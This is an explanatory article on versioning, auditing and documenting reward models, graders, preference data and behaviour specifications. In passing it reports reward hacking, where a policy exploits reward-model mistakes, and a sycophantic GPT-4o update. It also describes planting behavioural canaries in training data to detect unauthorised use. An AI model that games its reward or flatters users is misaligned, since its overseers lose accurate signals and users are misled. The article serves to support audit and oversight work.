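# Versioning, auditing and documenting reward models and other alignment training components

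## Reward models and the other parts of training that need version records

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. They then train it further to follow instructions, decline some requests and write in a particular style. This later training depends on parts that developers build separately and revise often: records of human judgements, models that score responses, grading instructions, test programs and written descriptions of the desired behaviour. A fault in any of these can end up in the finished model, and nobody can tell which part it came from by examining that model alone.

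Versioning gives every state of such a part its own identifier and keeps that state available, so people can tell exactly which reward model, prompt or dataset a training run used. Auditing means examining a part against some standard to find out what went into it and what it has come to reward. Documentation tells newcomers what a part is for, where it came from and where it fails. An audit without versioning is worth little, because the part the auditor examined may not be the one used in training.

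### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Most current recipes derive from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the pre-trained model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

In the first, supervised stage, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these examples until it produces similar ones. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT used four to nine answers per prompt, which makes 6 to 36 pairs. Records of which answer a person or a model judged better are called preference data.

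Developers train a reward model on the preference data to score responses. The InstructGPT team took the supervised model, removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and trained the rest to read a prompt and a response and output one number. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model (called the policy in this role) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

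Language models now write some of the training material that people once wrote. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes experiments in which the supervised stage begins with model-written documents in the style of pre-training text and continues with a small set of chat transcripts.

Some teams use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this embeds the preferences in the policy's weights, where they are opaque. An auditor can still examine the preference data but has no separate reward model to test.

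### What a reward model's score means

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, and divides top and bottom by the first term, the formula becomes

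P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1.0. Since sigmoid(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. For this pair, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so training changes the two scores much more when the prediction is wrong.

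Adding 10 to both scores gives A 12.0 and B 11.0, but the difference is still 1.0 and the prediction is still 73%. As Lambert points out, only differences matter. The training data doesn't determine where zero lies, and the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt.

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. If version 1 gives an answer 2.0 and version 2 gives it 12.0, that doesn't necessarily mean version 2 rates the answer higher. Any rule that compares a score with a fixed number, such as "discard answers below 1.5", changes meaning when version 2 replaces version 1. Before reinforcement learning began, the InstructGPT team shifted its reward model's scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Zero then represents the average score of those particular demonstrations, so they belong in the version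 record too.

Reward models can also differ in the spread of their scores. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap between two answers, inside the sigmoid of the training loss. The margin was larger where raters had expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped it for Llama 3. With a margin of 3, a reward model needs a gap of 4.0 to reach the same loss as a gap of 1.0 without a margin. If a team combines these scores with another grader's using fixed weights, a change in spread would alter how much each grader influences the total.

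### The parts that determine behaviour

A grader is anything that produces a reward, and a learned reward model is one kind. The table lists the graders and the data, tasks and texts they depend on.

| Part | What it does | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Scores responses on the pattern of past comparisons | The team that trains it |
| Prompted grader | A general language model that scores or compares responses, following instructions in its prompt | Whoever edits the prompt, and the supplier of the underlying model |
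| Rubric | Lists the criteria for a good response, often with weights | Researchers, subject experts or another language model |
| Program check | Runs unit tests or compares an answer with a known solution | Engineers |
| Training environment | Supplies the task, files and tools with which the policy works | Engineers and outside suppliers |
| Preference data | Shows which responses raters judged better | Data teams and annotation firms |
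| Instructions to raters | Tell raters what "better" means | Research and policy staff |
| Written behaviour specification | Describes the wanted behaviour, as a target for the other parts | Staff from many departments |

Learned reward models differ in what they score. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives one score to a whole response. An outcome reward model estimates whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

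For a prompted grader, the wording of the prompt is part of the reward. Lambert reprints an example prompt from a chat benchmark, in which the grader must judge two answers without being influenced by their length or order. Removing the instruction about length may change the verdicts, even though no model's weights have changed.

It is unsettled whether graders that write text, prompted or not, beat the older kind. Lambert finds that they tend to trail on reward model benchmarks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find that they typically do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. Both findings can be right because they cover different tasks. In one comparison in the survey, the text-writing kind took 92.5 seconds per thousand samples and the other took 18.7, which is one reason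 the survey recommends quick checks for easy cases and slower graders for doubtful ones. A team that follows this advice has several graders to track in a single run.

Program checks suit mathematics and code, where a computer can compare the result with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a team using them must still decide what to reward and by how much, since it may also care about style or length. For tasks without a single right answer, developers have turned to rubrics. A language model assesses the response against each criterion in the rubric, and the pipeline combines the results into one number.

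Rubrics also need records of how they were made. *RankBuffer* (2026) gave a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each query and seven existing responses ordered from best to worst. The model wrote three to five criteria for each query and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. The criteria then stayed fixed throughout training. Reproducing one of these rubrics would require the query, the seven responses and their order, the prompt, the model and its sampling settings.

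Written specifications are the component least directly connected to the reward. Companies publish little about who may edit the parts of their training pipelines, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is fairly open about the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from several departments approves the final text. The text usually describes behaviour intended for up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind it, so OpenAI tests models against the text with a suite described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The lag also means that a model's release date does not establish which version of the text its training reflects.

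Anthropic uses its equivalent, a constitution for Claude, more directly. Claude models use it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Editing the constitution can therefore change preference data even if the instructions for human raters stay the same.

The final reward in a modern training run usually comes from several of these parts. The pipeline in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses rubrics, small checking programs, and grading models with their prompts. The reward specification is everything that determines the final reward, including the weights, thresholds and normalisation used to combine these parts. Liu and colleagues recommend documenting and versioning all of it together with the reward model.

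### Treating the parts as engineering components

Software engineers manage large systems by dividing them into components. Each component has a fixed interface that specifies its inputs and outputs, a version number, tests that new versions must pass, and an owner who is responsible for it and approves changes. Other people can then use the component without reading its code and replace it without rebuilding everything around it.

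Several recent tools apply this to rewards. In *AlignTune* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of training, every reward function takes text and returns one number. A separate configuration holds each function's weight, threshold and normalisation. A composite reward might be 0.3 × length + 0.4 × sentiment + 0.3 × safety. A central registry lists the available functions. *AlignTune* argues that without a registry, reward code scatters across training programs and it becomes hard to tell which rewards each experiment used. *Reward Engine* (2026) stores each reward as a numbered package of criteria, each tied to a check that a computer can run. It counts reward versions separately from the steps of the model under evaluation, so the model can keep working while the reward stays fixed.

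Malomgré and Simoens take the idea furthest by proposing a reward model that is separate from any policy and that experts can inspect and repair. They use the term "Alignment Waste" for what happens when a team learns what to reward and how to act in one entangled process, because the result can't be transferred to the next model or corrected without retraining. Before a repair is adopted, an automated attacker would search the repaired area for new weaknesses, regression tests would check that what worked before still works, and a person would give final approval. Their position paper describes this design for language models but does not test it, so it shows that treating the reward model as a separate component is coherent but leaves open whether it would work at the scale of a commercial model.

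Two reward models may also have little in common beyond returning a single number. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for examining the internals of reward models, has to handle model families that name their layers differently and output stages that range from a single layer to several parts behind a switching mechanism. An audit tool written for one reward model may not run on another.

### Where the comparison with software fails

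A reward model learns its behaviour from data, unlike a software library, whose behaviour programmers write. It can therefore reward something that nobody chose even when its training code has no errors. For example, nobody wrote code to make certain OpenAI models mention goblins as often as they did. Tests help, but developers train a reward model because they cannot write down everything that makes a response good, so they cannot write a complete set of tests either.

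The quality of a reward model also depends on the policy it scores. Liu and colleagues used six process reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the policy was built on Mistral 7B, picking with a Skywork reward model gave 49.6% correct, and picking with a Qwen reward model trained on the PRM800K dataset gave 44.2%, a difference of 27 problems. When the policy was a newer Qwen model, the figures were 80.0% and 81.0%. Changing only the policy removed the Skywork model's lead, though the Qwen reward model's new lead of five problems may be chance.

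Reinforcement learning makes this dependence worse, because the policy changes in response to the scores. The reward model then has to score answers unlike those in its training data. Some of these answers exploit its mistakes, which leads to reward hacking, where the policy gets a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. The scores can become less and less reliable while the reward model's file stays identical, so a version number cannot show the decline.

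Changing one part of a system can also affect the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which drew on Google engineers' experience with live prediction systems, not on an experiment. They argued that if the values of one input shift, a learned system may use all its other inputs differently, and that changes to training settings, sampling methods and data selection can have similar effects. Even an unannounced correction to a faulty signal can do harm if the rest of the system has adjusted to the fault. In language model training, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but the updated model was sycophantic.

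InstructGPT used its reward model in three ways: to score answers during reinforcement learning, to choose which supervised model to continue with, and as the starting point for a second network that estimates future reward. Replacing the reward model therefore affects all three, though an engineer would first think of only one. Sculley and colleagues warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. They also criticize machine learning systems for passing around bare numbers, when a prediction should carry information about which model produced it and how to use it. The same criticism applies to a reward score with no version attached.

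"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" recommends handling an unstable signal by freezing a versioned copy and using it until an update has been fully vetted. The copy can go stale, and somebody has to maintain several versions at once. For reward models, staleness is the worse problem because the policy keeps changing after the reward model is frozen.

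## Recording exactly which version was used

Before a team can freeze a versioned copy of a reward, it has to know every part of that reward. Teams usually record the parts in a manifest, a machine-readable list with an exact identifier for each one. With a good manifest, someone who never worked on the project can find the same parts, check that they are unchanged, and rebuild the reward as far as possible.

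### What goes into the manifest

For a learned reward model, the manifest begins with the base model, whose weights were the starting point for training. Because a publisher can upload new weights under an old name, the manifest needs both the model's name and a hash of the weight files, which is a short fingerprint of their contents.

The next items to record are the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads, and the chat template, which adds markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Both are small files that usually come with the base model, so they are easy to forget. But if a team trains its reward model with one template and runs it with another, every input is in a format the model wasn't trained on, and the scores can shift without any error message.

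The version record should include a snapshot of the preference data, meaning a copy that nobody edits afterwards, along with the program that filtered the data and the instructions given to raters. A filter that drops answers of more than 2,000 words changes what the reward model learns about length, even though the raw data stays the same. If the team revised the instructions during collection, each preference record should show which version the rater was using.

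The manifest lists the code, library versions, hardware, settings and seed used for the training run. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which is used to shuffle the data, among other things.

The record for a prompted grader needs to include the full prompt with its rubric, the exact model used, and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. Some graders write their own criteria before they score a response. Liu and colleagues advise teams to log those criteria when possible, because they explain why a response got its reward.

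The last items to record are the thresholds, weights and normalisation constants used to combine several signals into one reward. Changing even one of them can change the reward substantially. Suppose a response scores 3.2 on a reward model whose scores have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its normalised score is (3.2 − 2.0) / 0.8 = 1.5. On a rubric with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the same response scores 0.60, which normalises to −0.5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If somebody replaces the 0.8 with 1.6, the reward drops to 0.25, although the response and both graders are unchanged.

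If the policy uses tools, the record needs more entries. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose a manifest with the versions of the checking program, tool definitions and test environment, plus hashes of the transcripts, so that someone else could recompute an episode's reward from the stored files. They also propose preventing the policy from writing to the checking program or the evidence store. The design has a small prototype, in which every task has one known answer and every tool gives the same output for the same input. The prototype doesn't show how well the design works with a grader whose verdicts vary.

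### Hashes and names that move

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing the word "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same content always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Anyone who has the file can recompute its hash years later and compare it with the recorded one.

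A manifest that lists the hashes of all the reward's parts can itself be hashed, which gives one identifier for the whole reward. The manifest's fields must always be in the same order, as Huang and Huang specify, because reordering them would change the hash. A hash doesn't show the size or meaning of a change. Correcting a comma and replacing half the dataset both produce an entirely new string, so people still want a readable version number beside it.

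A name such as "latest" is a pointer that a person or program moves from one version to another. This can be useful in reinforcement learning, where the machines that generate answers usually need the newest model weights. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that passes these weights between machines. Each training step produces a version with its own integer. A machine can request that integer, or it can request "latest" or "latest-k", which the system converts to an integer at that moment. If the newest version is 412, "latest-2" gives 410, but one step later it gives 411. A log that contains only "latest-2" therefore doesn't identify which version was used, and the same would be true for a reward model fetched by such a name.

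Outside suppliers also change which version a model name refers to. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which had three dated versions from 2024 and a default that could change with each release. If a team uses the general name for its grader, the reward can change in the middle of a training run without any change to the team's code.

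Many developers rely on general names. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects that use language models and flagged 381 of them (55%) for at least one call that did not fix the model version. They also flagged 44% for leaving the temperature unset. Their scanner reads one file at a time, so it wrongly flags projects that set these values in another file. In a manual check, about 87% of the version warnings were correct. The projects are ordinary applications, and developers of reward pipelines may be more careful. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest sending every call through one central piece of code that accepts only fixed identifiers, with automated tests that reject general names, which would suit both kinds of project.

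A fixed identifier helps only while the supplier keeps that version running. FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, advises customers to agree on a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before retiring a version and to let customers stay on the old one until they have finished moving. It also recommends including the model version in the outputs. For a grader, that would mean storing the version next to every score, which adds almost no overhead.

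### Following a one-line edit

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model with a reward that combines a learned reward model and a prompted grader. One line of the grader's rubric reads "The reply answers the customer's question." An employee adds "in its first sentence". The table shows the manifest before and after this edit. The identifiers are invented and much shorter than real hashes.

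| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 90ab | 90ab |
| Preference data and filters | d214 | d214 |
| Instructions to raters | 4e77 | 4e77 |
| Training code and seed | a3f9, 17 | a3f9, 17 |
| Reward model weights | 58c0 | 58c0 |
| **Rubric** | b8f0 | **31ca** |
| **Grader prompt, with rubric inserted** | 6d12 | **e905** |
| Grader model | 2fa4 | 2fa4 |
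| Reward model scores: mean, standard deviation | 2.0, 0.8 | 2.0, 0.8 |
| **Rubric scores: mean, standard deviation** | 0.70, 0.20 | **0.55, 0.20** |
| Weights: reward model, rubric | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| **Whole manifest** | c46b | **0d9e** |

The edit changes the hashes automatically, but somebody has to measure the new mean by running the edited grader on a fixed set of replies. The mean falls from 0.70 to 0.55 because fewer replies satisfy the stricter line. If the company forgot this step, an average reply would get (0.55 − 0.70) / 0.20 = −0.75 on the rubric, which would lower its total reward by 0.30. A rule that discards replies with a total below zero would then discard many that it used to keep. The reward model's weights stay the same because the rubric wasn't used to train them.

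To find which models the edit concerns, the company needs a lineage graph, with arrows from each artefact to everything made with it. Suppose the company trained policy A with the old manifest. It also used the old grader to pick the 20,000 best conversations from its archive, then trained policy B on them by imitation alone. It trained policy C with the reward model but without the rubric. The arrows from the old rubric, b8f0, lead to A and B but not to C. An engineer could easily miss B, because no grader ran during its training.

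The edit affects only later training runs. A and B were trained with the old rubric, so if the employee changed the line because it rewarded something harmful, A and B are the models to check, along with any later model trained on their outputs.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew lineage graphs for the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One family, which starts from an IBM model called Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Developers sometimes merge several models into one, so a model can have more than one parent. The graphs rely on tags on each model's page that give the parent's name, but not which version of the parent's files the developer used. This hardly matters for a survey of the whole site, but a company tracing a fault should link the hash of each model's files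 to the hash of its parent's files.

### What a version number could promise

Software developers often use semantic versioning, which gives each release a three-part number, such as 2.3.0. They increase the first (major) number when the new release may break programs that worked with the old one, the second (minor) number when they add features without breaking those programs, and the third (patch) number when they only fix bugs.

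There is no agreed equivalent of semantic versioning for reward models, but the scheme could be adapted. A major version would change what the score means, through a new criterion, new rater instructions, a different chat template or a different scale. A minor version would apply the same standard more widely, for example after training on preference data in another language, while keeping scores on a fixed set of old cases within an agreed tolerance. A patch would leave every score unchanged apart from rounding, as when engineers speed up the serving code. Four extra words in a rubric can therefore be a major change, and the customer-service reward would go from 2.3.0 to 3.0.0 even though a software engineer judging by the size of the edit would probably have called it a patch.

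It is hard to say whether a new version of a reward model is "backward compatible", meaning that it breaks nothing. A software library has specified behavior, so a function that sorts a list must still sort it after an update. A reward model takes in text and returns a number, and practically every new version does that too. But users depend on the pattern of its scores, which nobody has written down in full.

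Compatibility also depends on how a team uses the scores. If version 2 doubles every score from version 1, a team that picks the best of eight answers will still pick the same one, because the ranking is unchanged. A team that relies on a fixed threshold or fixed weights will get different results.

Training makes compatibility between versions even harder to judge. Two versions may agree on 99% of a test set, but a policy trained with the new version may learn to exploit a weakness in the remaining 1% or outside the test set. Compatibility tests can reduce this risk, but a version number can only show which tests the new version passed.

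### How developers number their models in practice

The best evidence on how versions are numbered in practice covers language models in general and dates from 2024. For *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) collected 196,211 language models in March 2024 and kept the 52,227 whose base model and size they could identify. They found 148 different naming patterns in a sample of 384 names.

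Only 3,471 of the 52,227 models, or 6.64%, had a version in the name. Two-thirds of those used whole numbers such as v2, and the rest used forms such as v1.2. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search required the letter v and would have missed names ending in "7b-1.1".

Meanwhile the files kept changing. Ajibode and colleagues counted 524,419 changes to weight files, about ten for every model in the study. Not every change is a version that anyone used, since a developer may upload several unfinished states in one afternoon. Even so, a name with no version gives a user no hint that the weights have changed since last week. Hugging Face does store a hash for each change, so a careful user can fix the exact state. (The study's abstract gives 40.87% as the share of weight changes that names and documentation fail to reflect. In the body of the paper, 40.87% is the share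 of all file changes that touched weights.)

Ajibode and colleagues also compared neighbouring versions of the same model to see whether major version numbers marked bigger changes. Major versions had more changes on average (31 versus 10), but the differences across nine categories were not statistically significant. They conclude that developers may be choosing the numbers arbitrarily. Users of a public reward model therefore can't assume that "v2" means its scores have changed meaning, or that moving from v1.1 to v1.2 is safe.

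Rebuilding these models would also usually be impossible. Only 8,157 of them, or 15.6%, had their training data listed in the field Hugging Face provides for it. In a sample of models with that field empty, 12% had the data named in their description and 2% had a link to it.

*Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) is more recent and measures something slightly different. It examined 191,375 Hugging Face repositories in May 2026, chosen through searches for small and derived models, and found that 53.5% had an explicit field for the model they came from. It also examined 2,214 papers about such models. Only 18.1% combined usable evidence of the parent model with released code or files, and 6.1% met a stricter standard that required assets such as weights or data. In a check of 200 papers, an expert could place 79% in a family of models but could identify one clear parent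 family for only 28%.

The two studies don't show whether numbering has improved since 2024, because they used different samples and addressed different questions. But the later one suggests that incomplete lineage is still common. Lu and colleagues propose a record with seven fields, including the model's role, its relation to its parent, the strength of the evidence for that relation, and the files released. They could fill in all seven from public pages for MobileLLM-R1-360M, a small reasoning model. No field is a version number or a hash, so a team using the record for reward models would have to add one.

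### What the tools guarantee

Several kinds of tool can hold this information, and their guarantees differ.

Data version control extends Git, the program most developers use to track changes in code, to files too big for it. The large files go into separate storage, and Git keeps a small text file with the hash of each. A developer who restores an old version of the code can then get the matching data, as long as it is still in storage.

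A model registry is a catalogue that links a model's name and version number to its stored files, often with notes on how the model was made. Many registries also offer movable labels such as "production". Like "latest", these labels can later point to a different version, so a training log that records only the label doesn't show which version was used.

In cryptographic signing, a publisher uses a secret key to sign a set of file hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files. This check would reveal that an attacker had replaced a reward model on a download server. It offers no protection if the attacker has stolen the key, or if the publisher unknowingly signed a model that was badly biased or trained on poisoned data.

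A bill of materials is a standard list of a product's components, with their suppliers, licences and hashes. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, originally covered ordinary software and later added fields for AI models and datasets. A common format lets a company's tools search thousands of products for one compromised dataset. But the producer fills in the list, and it can pass an automated format check even if information is missing. Details specific to rewards, such as normalisation constants, will probably have to go in the general-purpose fields.

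| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data version control | Which data went with which code | Whether the data was suitable, and whether storage still has it |
| Model registry | Which files a version number refers to | Whether the notes are true, and where movable labels pointed earlier |
| Signature | Who signed the files, and that nobody has changed them since | Whether the model is any good |
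| Bill of materials | What the producer declares is inside | Whether the declaration is complete |

A team that trains reward models for its own use gets most of the benefit from the first two. Signatures and bills of materials become more useful once files pass between organisations.

### What nobody can rebuild exactly

A complete manifest doesn't guarantee that a second training run will give the same reward model. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers at once, and the order can vary from run to run. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps, so two runs with the same data, code and seed can end with different weights. Software libraries offer settings that force a fixed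 order, but these usually slow training, and a different processor or library version may still change the result.

In reinforcement learning, the model version that writes a given answer may also depend on timing if some machines generate answers while others update the weights. A log can record the version number for each episode, but a rerun won't necessarily repeat the same sequence of versions.

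It helps to keep the finished weights as well as the recipe. With the stored file and its hash, people can use exactly the same reward model again, and with the recipe they can train a similar one and check how similar it is on a fixed set of comparisons. Repeating the training with a few different seeds gives a rough idea of how much two versions can differ by chance, which is useful to know before crediting an improvement to new data.

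Graders from outside suppliers are a worse problem, because the team never had the weights. Once the supplier retires the model named in the manifest, nobody outside can run it. If the team stored every prompt, response and verdict, it can still recompute the rewards from old runs, including with different reward weights or thresholds, but it can't find out how the old grader would have scored a new answer. A model with public weights avoids this problem only if the team keeps its own copy, because, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out, a publisher can update or withdraw an open model.

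A company may also have to delete some of its preference data. If the data includes conversations with customers and one of them exercises a legal right to deletion, the company must change the old snapshot, which will then no longer match its recorded hash. The company can prepare by giving each record a random identifier and keeping a list of deletions. An auditor could then confirm, for example, that 212 of 80,000 records have been deleted and that the other 79,788 are unchanged. Random identifiers are safer than hashes of the text, because somebody could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it. If the company retrains on the remaining data, it should record the result as a new version.

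### Which specification trained which model?

Written behaviour specifications are easy to version because they are plain text. OpenAI has published dated editions of its Model Spec since May 2024 and keeps the text in a public Git repository, where anyone can compare editions line by line to see what the company added and roughly when. For example, the December 2025 edition added principles for users under 18.

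It shows much less about any particular model, because training can lag behind the text. The February 2025 edition already included a rule against sycophancy, two months before an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

Anthropic's history is harder to follow. In May 2023 the company published a constitution for Claude, mostly a list of short principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it mentioned an additional principle on respect for disability rights, which links that change in the text to a specific model family. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that explains its reasons.

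In late 2025, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on that document. Anyone who tried at the time to identify the model's specification from the published versions would have arrived at the list from 2023.

An outsider therefore can't usually tell which edition of the specification was used to train a given model. The companies could fix this with little effort by publishing, with each model, the date and hash of the specification used at each stage of training. The hash would reveal almost nothing about a text that was still confidential, but once the company released the text, anyone could check that it matched the hash.

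## Checking the data and text that a reward model receives

A matching hash shows that a preference dataset is the one the team recorded, but not that the data is free of mistakes. Somebody therefore has to inspect the contents of the dataset, as well as the text that graders receive during reinforcement learning.

### How often raters agree

The simplest measure of preference data is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two people working separately chose the same answer. The InstructGPT team reported that its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that raters in a second group, whose judgements it did not use for training, did so 77% of the time. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowd workers.

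Two people who guessed at random would agree on about half the pairs, so 63% is lower than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs. If they had chosen independently but kept the same totals, they would have agreed on 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 51% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

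kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. For example, two raters labeling 100 responses might agree that 90 are safe and 2 are harmful, and disagree on the other 8, with each rater marking 4 of those as harmful. Their agreement rate is 92%, but their kappa is only 0.29. For preference pairs shown in random order, chance agreement is close to one half, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. That gives about 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters and 0.26 for Anthropic's comparison.

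### From disagreement to an error rate

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the two answers are equally good, or because people want different things from an assistant. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish these causes, but it can give a rough estimate of the error rate. If every pair has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e, two raters disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 27% implies an error rate of about 16%. The true error rate is lower if many pairs are close calls, and higher if raters share a mistake, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

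In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data and averaged the ten score differences for each pair of answers. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the answer that the rater had rejected. This is an easy way to find pairs worth rechecking, but it is unreliable for correcting them automatically because models trained on the same data can share the same bias.

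Randomly scattered label errors do less damage than errors that all point the same way, which the reward model learns as a preference. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons and the difference shrinks to 1.05, but the reward model still ranks A above B.

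Errors in the test set also make scores misleading. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will score 80%, and a model that has learned the raters' mistakes may score higher.

A practical audit starts with a random sample that experts relabel without seeing the original labels. If they reject 48 labels out of 400, the estimated error rate is 12%, give or take about 3 percentage points. The auditor then breaks the errors down by rater, language, subject and position on the screen to see whether they cluster. The auditor can also show some raters a pair they judged a month ago, with the order of the answers swapped, to measure how often they contradict their earlier judgments.

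Developers publish little about these checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that crowd workers help with preference selection and that the company cleans its training data by removing duplicates and classifying documents. Its passages on these topics give no agreement or error rates.

### Changed instructions and repeated records

If every preference record shows which version of the instructions the rater had, an auditor can compare the labels from before and after a revision. The comparison is only fair if the pairs are similar, so a team can keep a few hundred anchor pairs and give them to the same raters under both versions. If the raters chose the longer answer in 62% of the anchor pairs before the revision and in 51% after it, the team knows that the new wording weakened their preference for longer answers. If the team still pools the labels from both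 versions, the reward model will learn a mixture of two standards. Repeating the anchor pairs every month also catches drift in the raters' habits when the instructions have not changed.

Exact duplicates are easy to find by hashing each record. Finding near-duplicates, such as two answers that differ in one sentence, requires comparing shared word sequences. Both kinds give some judgements extra weight, and they contaminate the test set if one copy is in it and the other is in the training set.

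Rankings also create hidden repetition, because each of nine ranked answers appears in eight pairs. When the InstructGPT team shuffled such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team trained on all the pairs from each prompt together. For the same reason, no prompt in the test set should appear in the training set. If two copies of a pair have opposite labels, however, they provide evidence about the error rate without any extra labeling.

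### Testing whether somebody trained on particular data

A company can answer most questions about permission from its own records, by tracing each preference record to its source and checking the terms that applied there. An outsider, such as a customer whose documents the company promised not to train on, can examine only the finished model.

The traditional test uses a canary, an item planted in data to reveal whether somebody used it. The auditor plants a random string and checks whether the trained model assigns that string an unusually high probability. This works when a model learns to reproduce text. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from scores on its own answers, so it may never learn the string. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested such strings and reported an AUROC of 0.54. AUROC is the probability that a model trained on the data gets a higher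 test score than one that wasn't, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Their alternative plants a habit. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks questions about them, and adds an instruction that links the marker to a distinctive style, such as a row of emoji or a signature in capitals. The auditor then gives better feedback to answers in that style. If the provider trains on the documents together with the feedback, the reward model learns to prefer the style whenever the marker is present, and the policy picks up some of that preference. To test for it, the auditor takes new documents, makes a copy of each with the marker added, and computes

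score = average of [log P(style | document with marker) − log P(style | document without marker)].

Chen and colleagues trained 100 small policies on each of two datasets, and half of the policies broke the supposed promise. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant policies, the test caught 67% of the violators on question answering (interval 33% to 77%; AUROC 0.756) and 60% on meeting summaries. The average score on question answering was only 0.08, meaning the planted style was about 8% more likely, so the auditor has to average over many documents.

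The test requires token-level log probabilities from the model, which some commercial interfaces provide, but not access to its weights. Inserting enough canaries is harder. They made up 1% of the training records in these experiments, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. A 1% share would be about 310 records in a dataset of InstructGPT's size (31,000) and 1,440 in one of 144,000. The canaries must also pass any filtering the provider does.

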